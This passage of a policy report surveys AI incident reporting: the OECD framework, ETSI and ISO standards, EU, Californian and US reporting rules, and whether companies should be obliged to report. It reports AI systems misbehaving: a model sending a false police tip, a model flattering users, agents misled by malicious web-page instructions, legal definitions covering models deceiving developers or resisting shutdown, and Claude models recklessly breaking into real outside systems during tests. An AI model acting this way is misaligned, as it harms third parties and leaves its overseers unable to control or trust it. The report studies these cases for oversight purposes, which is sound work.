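Attacks are also hard to pick out from the completed forms. One answer combines intentional misuse with overreliance, so it covers both a thief and a doctor who trusts a wrong diagnosis. A separate checkbox for "unintended/wrongful" use has the same problem. Someone would have to read the descriptions to find the attacks.

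Grosse and McGregor also think it would be a mistake to add security questions for everyone. Many AI incidents have no attacker, and requiring detailed documentation of an attack would make it harder to report an injury by a robot or a violation of human rights. They point out, by comparison, that a leaf of lettuce can kill someone even if no one attacked the food supply.

Grosse and McGregor suggest extending the framework with fields that apply only to security incidents, such as a classification of the vulnerability. Another option they propose is to flag security incidents and handle them in a separate process that stays compatible with the common form. Extensions would keep everything about an event in one record, while a separate process would make it easier to protect sensitive details. Both options depend on someone recognising a security incident, which may be impossible at first,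 so they also want a clear route for moving a case from safety staff to security staff.

Standards bodies have begun to take both approaches. ETSI, a European standards organisation, plans an extension for security data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is separating the work, with one workstream planned on cyberattacks against AI and another on harm from misuse and malfunction, according to its *AI Incident Management*. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) advises governments to collect security incidents first and label them clearly, because governments already have institutions for that kind of data.

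### Who uses the framework

The OECD planned to test the framework by letting people submit reports to AIM. The OECD's methodology page still describes the submission process as "currently being developed", as it did in September 2025. Meanwhile, AIM's language models use some of the framework's items, such as country, industry and affected stakeholders, to tag news stories. This tagging tests whether the categories suit press coverage, but not whether a victim or an engineer can complete the form or would report anything that the press had missed.

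There is also little sign that governments use the framework. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to try it but do not name any that have. The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025), an entry in its policy directory, describes the framework as active and non-binding but names no participating countries. The OECD last updated that entry in July 2025, so some authority may have started using the framework since. The 44 countries of the Global Partnership on AI approved the framework by consensus, but this did not commit them to using it.

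In March 2026, ETSI published two specifications based on the OECD's work. One of them, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026), describes how organisations can find each other's incident databases without a central register. Each organisation publishes a list of the resources it knows about, and any server can copy the list. A list can mark a whole database as members-only, but not a single sensitive report.

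The second specification, ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026), turns the OECD's items into a record that computers can exchange. It keeps the original 29 items, with the same seven mandatory, and adds a mandatory version number, for a total of 30 fields. Unlike the OECD, ETSI also asks submitters for a physical address, which some members of the public may be reluctant to give.

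The record contains apparent copying errors. Its severity list includes "incident" twice and omits "disaster". Its list of AI tasks omits content generation, the category that covers deepfakes. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* introduces the framework with the case of a woman who lost €830,000 to scammers using deepfakes of Brad Pitt, which fits none of the tasks on ETSI's list. Submitters can type their own answers, but these are harder to count. The machine-readable template also lacks several commas and has placeholders for its web addresses, so software would reject it as printed.

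ETSI names a third part, the "Security Container", which would be the kind of extension Grosse and McGregor asked for. The responsible ETSI committee's home page, *TC SAI*, lists standards for the first two parts but not the third.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are working on a global version of the framework, ISO/IEC 25870. In *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, presented at a NIST workshop in May 2026, Michael Garris, who edits the draft, said the OECD had asked the two bodies' joint AI committee in spring 2025 to turn the framework into a standard. At the time of the workshop, the draft had 36 items, its editors wanted to keep it compatible with the OECD's list, and the target date was October 2027. ISO's own page lists the project at the same early stage, with a working group draft that must still pass several rounds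 before publication.

The two standards define "incident" differently. ETSI copies the OECD's definition, which requires harm to have happened. The ISO draft defines an incident as an event that "results or can result in harm" and explicitly includes near misses, which are hazards under ETSI's specification. Software could convert records between the two standards if ISO keeps the OECD's severity levels, which separate hazards from incidents. If it does not, anyone who combines the two sets of records will have to separate the near misses by hand.

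Garris also says the ISO standard will not specify who must report an incident, when they must report it, or which body should receive the report.

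## Who should have to report, and whether the rules fit together

Governments have to settle those questions, starting with whether to oblige AI companies to report at all. The case for mandated reports, which a law obliges a developer or user of an AI system to send to an authority, rests on four premises:

1. The press finds only some of the harm that AI causes.
2. Developers hold the facts about why an incident happened.
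3. Developers will not publish those facts unasked.
4. A legal duty would bring the facts out.

The argument is strong for severe and clearly defined events. It is weaker for near misses and for anything the developer has not noticed.

### Testing the premises

News-based records have skewed coverage, which supports the claim about the press. Even a diligent reporter would miss some incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. Until then, a journalist who saw the tip would have had little reason to connect it with AI.

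Developers hold most of the evidence about causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an agent's failure into faults in the system (such as poor training data), features of the situation (such as a web page with malicious instructions) and the agent's own errors (such as misreading a request). To tell these apart, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, its design documents and details of its tools, which public databases rarely have. In the AIXBT theft, logs could probably show whether the attacker had deceived the agent.

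Even with the evidence, a developer may not know the cause. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o overly flattering, OpenAI could only suggest that several changes, each apparently beneficial, had combined to cause this. Developers also miss incidents. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents in the generative AI cloud services they analyzed. Companies that build products on a developer's model hold their own evidence, so requiring only developers to report would leave out some of the facts.

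McGregor argued in June 2026 that companies stay silent because incident reports can be used against them in court. Someone who sues over a defective product has to prove harm, and an incident report is a written record of harm that they can obtain through discovery, the court procedure that forces a party to hand over documents. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. McGregor thinks that companies therefore collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes as incident reports without describing anything as a harm.

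Still, companies do publish some incidents. Anthropic itself disclosed the Philadelphia tip, and told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the developers that have agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, although it is unclear how much they use the agreement. The third premise is therefore too strong, though companies still choose what to disclose and outsiders cannot tell what they have left out.

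Other industries provide the best evidence on whether a legal duty to report works. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare nine of them. Manufacturers that are legally required to report submit an estimated 90% of reports in MedWatch, the US database for problems with drugs and medical devices. Wei and Heim also cite Kesari (2023), who found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

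Companies can exploit a loosely worded duty to report. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole.

A deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident also doesn't speed up detection. In the Philadelphia case, Anthropic took about two months to notice the tip, and the call to the police followed after a much shorter delay. A strict reporting deadline could have shortened only the second delay. A law would have to require better monitoring to shorten the first.

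Most reporting mandates cover only severe harm. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI incidents are similar, a duty to report only severe harm would leave out most of the events that engineers could learn from.

### Confidential reports and the hybrid proposal

Aviation deals with the fear of blame by separating the people who collect reports from the people who punish. Pilots and other staff send reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the aviation regulator cannot use the reports for enforcement, with some exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. McGregor wants the same blameless culture for AI, reasoning that people report failures when they expect their reports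 to lead to prevention rather than punishment.

The aviation model does not always work in other industries. US railways have a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because these companies compete fiercely and already withhold technical details of their models. Some of aviation's other voluntary schemes also depend on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry.

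Confidentiality disadvantages everyone outside the scheme. McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. That could make products safer, but injured customers and other companies whose products have the same fault would learn nothing from it. Wei and Heim find that few systems both encourage learning and hold companies responsible, because the two goals call for opposite designs. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

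Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose three channels under one national framework. Their paper, for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, combines:

- mandatory reports of certain incidents by the organisations responsible
- voluntary reports by individuals and groups, for incidents outside the mandate
- citizen reports by the public, journalists and watchdog groups

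Dixon and Frase argue for combining three reporting channels because single-channel systems have weaknesses. Voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. Citizen reporting, on which the AIID depends, does not guarantee complete coverage. They also want all three channels to collect a standard set of information, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, as already happens in transport.

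The combination would address several of the problems above. A bank's rejected loan applicants could report a pattern that the bank had not noticed, and the investigators could then ask for the logs. But the proposal doesn't specify how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it. According to Sidhu and colleagues, Dixon and Frase argued in 2025 for compulsory reports of all incidents and near misses, whatever their severity. That would catch small harms that add up, but it would also create more reports to read. Requiring reports for a narrow set of incidents and accepting voluntary reports on a wide range seems a better start, because a company can comply with a clear trigger and the authority is less likely to receive more trivial cases than it can handle.

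### What the main rules require

The European Union and California already have reporting laws. In June 2026, members of the US House of Representatives introduced two bills. H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), would set up a voluntary programme at NIST, while H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would make reporting compulsory.

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
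|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, breach of fundamental-rights law | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National authority |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incident | Without undue delay | EU AI Office |
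| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | State Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority for the 24-hour report |
| H.R. 9333 (bill) | Anyone, voluntarily | AI flaw | None | National database |
| H.R. 9477 (bill) | Developers that the Commerce Secretary designates | Evasion of human control, theft of a model, dangerous capabilities, some near misses | 7 days, sooner for imminent danger | Commerce Department |

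The AI systems that the EU classes as high-risk include those used in hiring and credit. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems, which would in practice also delay most reports under Article 73. The reporting duty for general-purpose models is separate, and the Commission has published a separate template for it.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is death or bodily injury caused by someone tampering with or stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). The second is death or bodily injury caused by loss of control over a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The fourth requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in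 a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act has adopted the same definition. An earlier version of the act would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

H.R. 9477 would require developers to report much more, including behaviour such as resisting shutdown and the discovery that a model could materially help with cyberattacks or weapons. Under the OECD's definitions, a capability that nobody has used is at most a hazard. The bill also covers serious dangers that only luck or a third party averted, much as the AIID does. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation.

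In return, the bill would keep the reports secret from the public and limit their use. The public could not obtain them under freedom-of-information laws, and nobody could use them as evidence against the developer. Governments could use them to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, but not to regulate or punish the developer for the incident. A plaintiff could still sue using evidence from elsewhere, but people who never learn of an incident would have no reason to look for that evidence. The Commerce Secretary would have to inform congressional leaders, but the bill does not require a public summary or notice to the people affected.

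California likewise exempts reports from its public-records law but requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised summaries every year from 2027. This protects the details while giving the public some idea of what companies report. A federal law could do the same.

H.R. 9333 is mainly about flaws, meaning conditions or behaviours that could let a system violate a safety or security policy, whether or not any harm results. McGregor welcomed it as a path to federal incident reporting. Its sponsor, Deborah Ross, later offered the U.S. Congress' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026), which would create a national database of flaws. For incidents, NIST would only gather interested parties to consider a voluntary process and assess whether tracking is worth its cost. NIST would have three years to report back to Congress.

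Neither bill had become law when its status was last recorded. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* lists H.R. 9333 among the bills the committee approved. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that none of those 11 had reached the House floor. H.R. 9477 was in the Energy and Commerce Committee in July, according to LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026). Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027.

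The White House has moved faster. Hoefer reports that its Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October 2026 that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and then put a defence official in charge of designing the process. The same month, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices, including notifying the government and the people affected.

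### The test break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

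Article 73 almost certainly did not require a report. A model in a developer's cybersecurity test is not a high-risk system on the market, and none of the break-ins is known to have caused harm serious enough for the article to apply.

The EU's reporting duty for general-purpose models is the most likely of the existing rules to apply. Developers can meet it by following a code of practice, which Anthropic has signed. The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach related to a model. A break-in by a model seems to qualify, but whether each one had to be reported depends on how serious it was and whether the EU's AI Act covered the model at that stage.

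California's SB 53 probably did not apply. It counts loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and its clause on deception requires the model to deceive its developer, which Anthropic did not find. New York's definition gives the same result. So when no one is hurt, California's law covers a model that deceives its developer but not one that openly breaks into a stranger's computer.

H.R. 9333 would not have required a report either, because everything in it is voluntary. H.R. 9477 would probably have required a report within seven days if the Commerce Department had already designated the models. The bill covers attempts to gain unauthorised access to systems, and exempts them only if a test designed to elicit the behaviour was its sole cause, the model was not in production, and the behaviour does not indicate how the model would act in deployment.

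The tests were not meant to elicit attacks on real outsiders, though Anthropic could argue that they were meant to elicit hacking. A tendency to ignore signs that a target is real could also easily matter in deployment. It is less clear whether a model that believes it has permission is "attempting" to gain unauthorised access. The Commerce Department would need to settle this in its guidelines, since mistakes about what is a test are likely to recur.

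The federal practices are voluntary and came too late to cover these incidents. Under their definition, an agent causes a control incident if it takes a significant step that nobody ordered and so undermines limits its operator has set or implied. The break-ins probably qualify, although Anthropic had told the models to attack something. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues on national security grounds for a legal duty to report, but the duty would apply only after deployment, so it might not have covered the break-ins.

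### What governments share so far

Reporting systems are interoperable if countries can exchange and compare records even though their rules differ. This requires some common vocabulary, forms, thresholds and data. The most progress has been on vocabulary. The EU's definition of a serious incident closely follows the OECD's, and ETSI has copied the OECD's terms. The American rules differ from the OECD's and from each other. California uses "critical safety incidents", H.R. 9333 uses "flaws", and the federal practices use "control incidents", each with a different meaning.

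The OECD's framework and ETSI's version of it provide a shared form, but the authorities that receive compulsory reports don't have to use either. Sidhu and colleagues find that the Commission's templates collect product identifiers, software versions and separate dates for the start, end and detection of an incident. The OECD's form collects more information about how people use the system and which groups it harmed. A company with an incident in several countries may have to describe it more than once.

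Countries have no common threshold for reporting, though California and New York share one. The EU's and California's thresholds overlap only partly. A hiring system that illegally rejects older applicants could trigger a report in the EU but not in California, while a model that deceives its developer without causing harm could trigger one in California but not in the EU. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, as a way to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The bill would require incident reports from large developers and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), would bar states from imposing their own new duties on catastrophic risk.

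Governments do not pool mandated reports on AI. The secrecy that encourages companies to report also makes pooling harder. H.R. 9477, for instance, lets the Commerce Department share reports with other US agencies but does not provide for sharing them with foreign ones. Pooling is difficult even within one country. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them duplicates.

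Some national variation is reasonable, because countries protect different rights and their courts treat companies' records differently. *AI Incident Reporting*, a review of early regulation, found that China's main AI rules focused on reports of unlawful content, a category that democracies would not want to adopt. Governments also benefit from trying different reporting triggers, since there is so little evidence about which ones work.

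Countries with different reporting thresholds can still compare incidents if their records contain the same basic facts. Suppose one country requires reports of deaths and receives 10, while another requires reports of deaths and serious injuries and receives 40. If the second country's records show that 12 of the 40 involved deaths, analysts can compare 10 with 12. They could not do this if the records labelled all 40 only as "serious incidents". Agreeing on a few compulsory facts, including the date, the system and the type of harm, would therefore achieve more than a long negotiation over a single threshold.

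Current efforts are still mostly at the discussion stage. The Future Society (2026) reports on closed-door discussions in Athens that built on the OECD's work and covered the institutions needed to prevent and prepare for serious incidents. In the United States, more than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on incident management in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists information sharing and the division of responsibility between developers, deployers and users as future work.

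The most ambitious proposal is the "Manchester Compact" on AI, which the UK plans to seek during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026. The compact would cover the disclosure of risks and incidents, along with human oversight, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so even a short list of facts to disclose would reach most of the leading developers. But a general promise of disclosure would not settle how serious a risk or incident must be before it is reported, what form the report should take, or who should receive it.

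Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. Nuclear safety works in the opposite order, because countries generally need a national reporting system before they can join the one run by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In 2024, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, warned that the government had no central picture of new AI harms and should not have to learn about them from the news.
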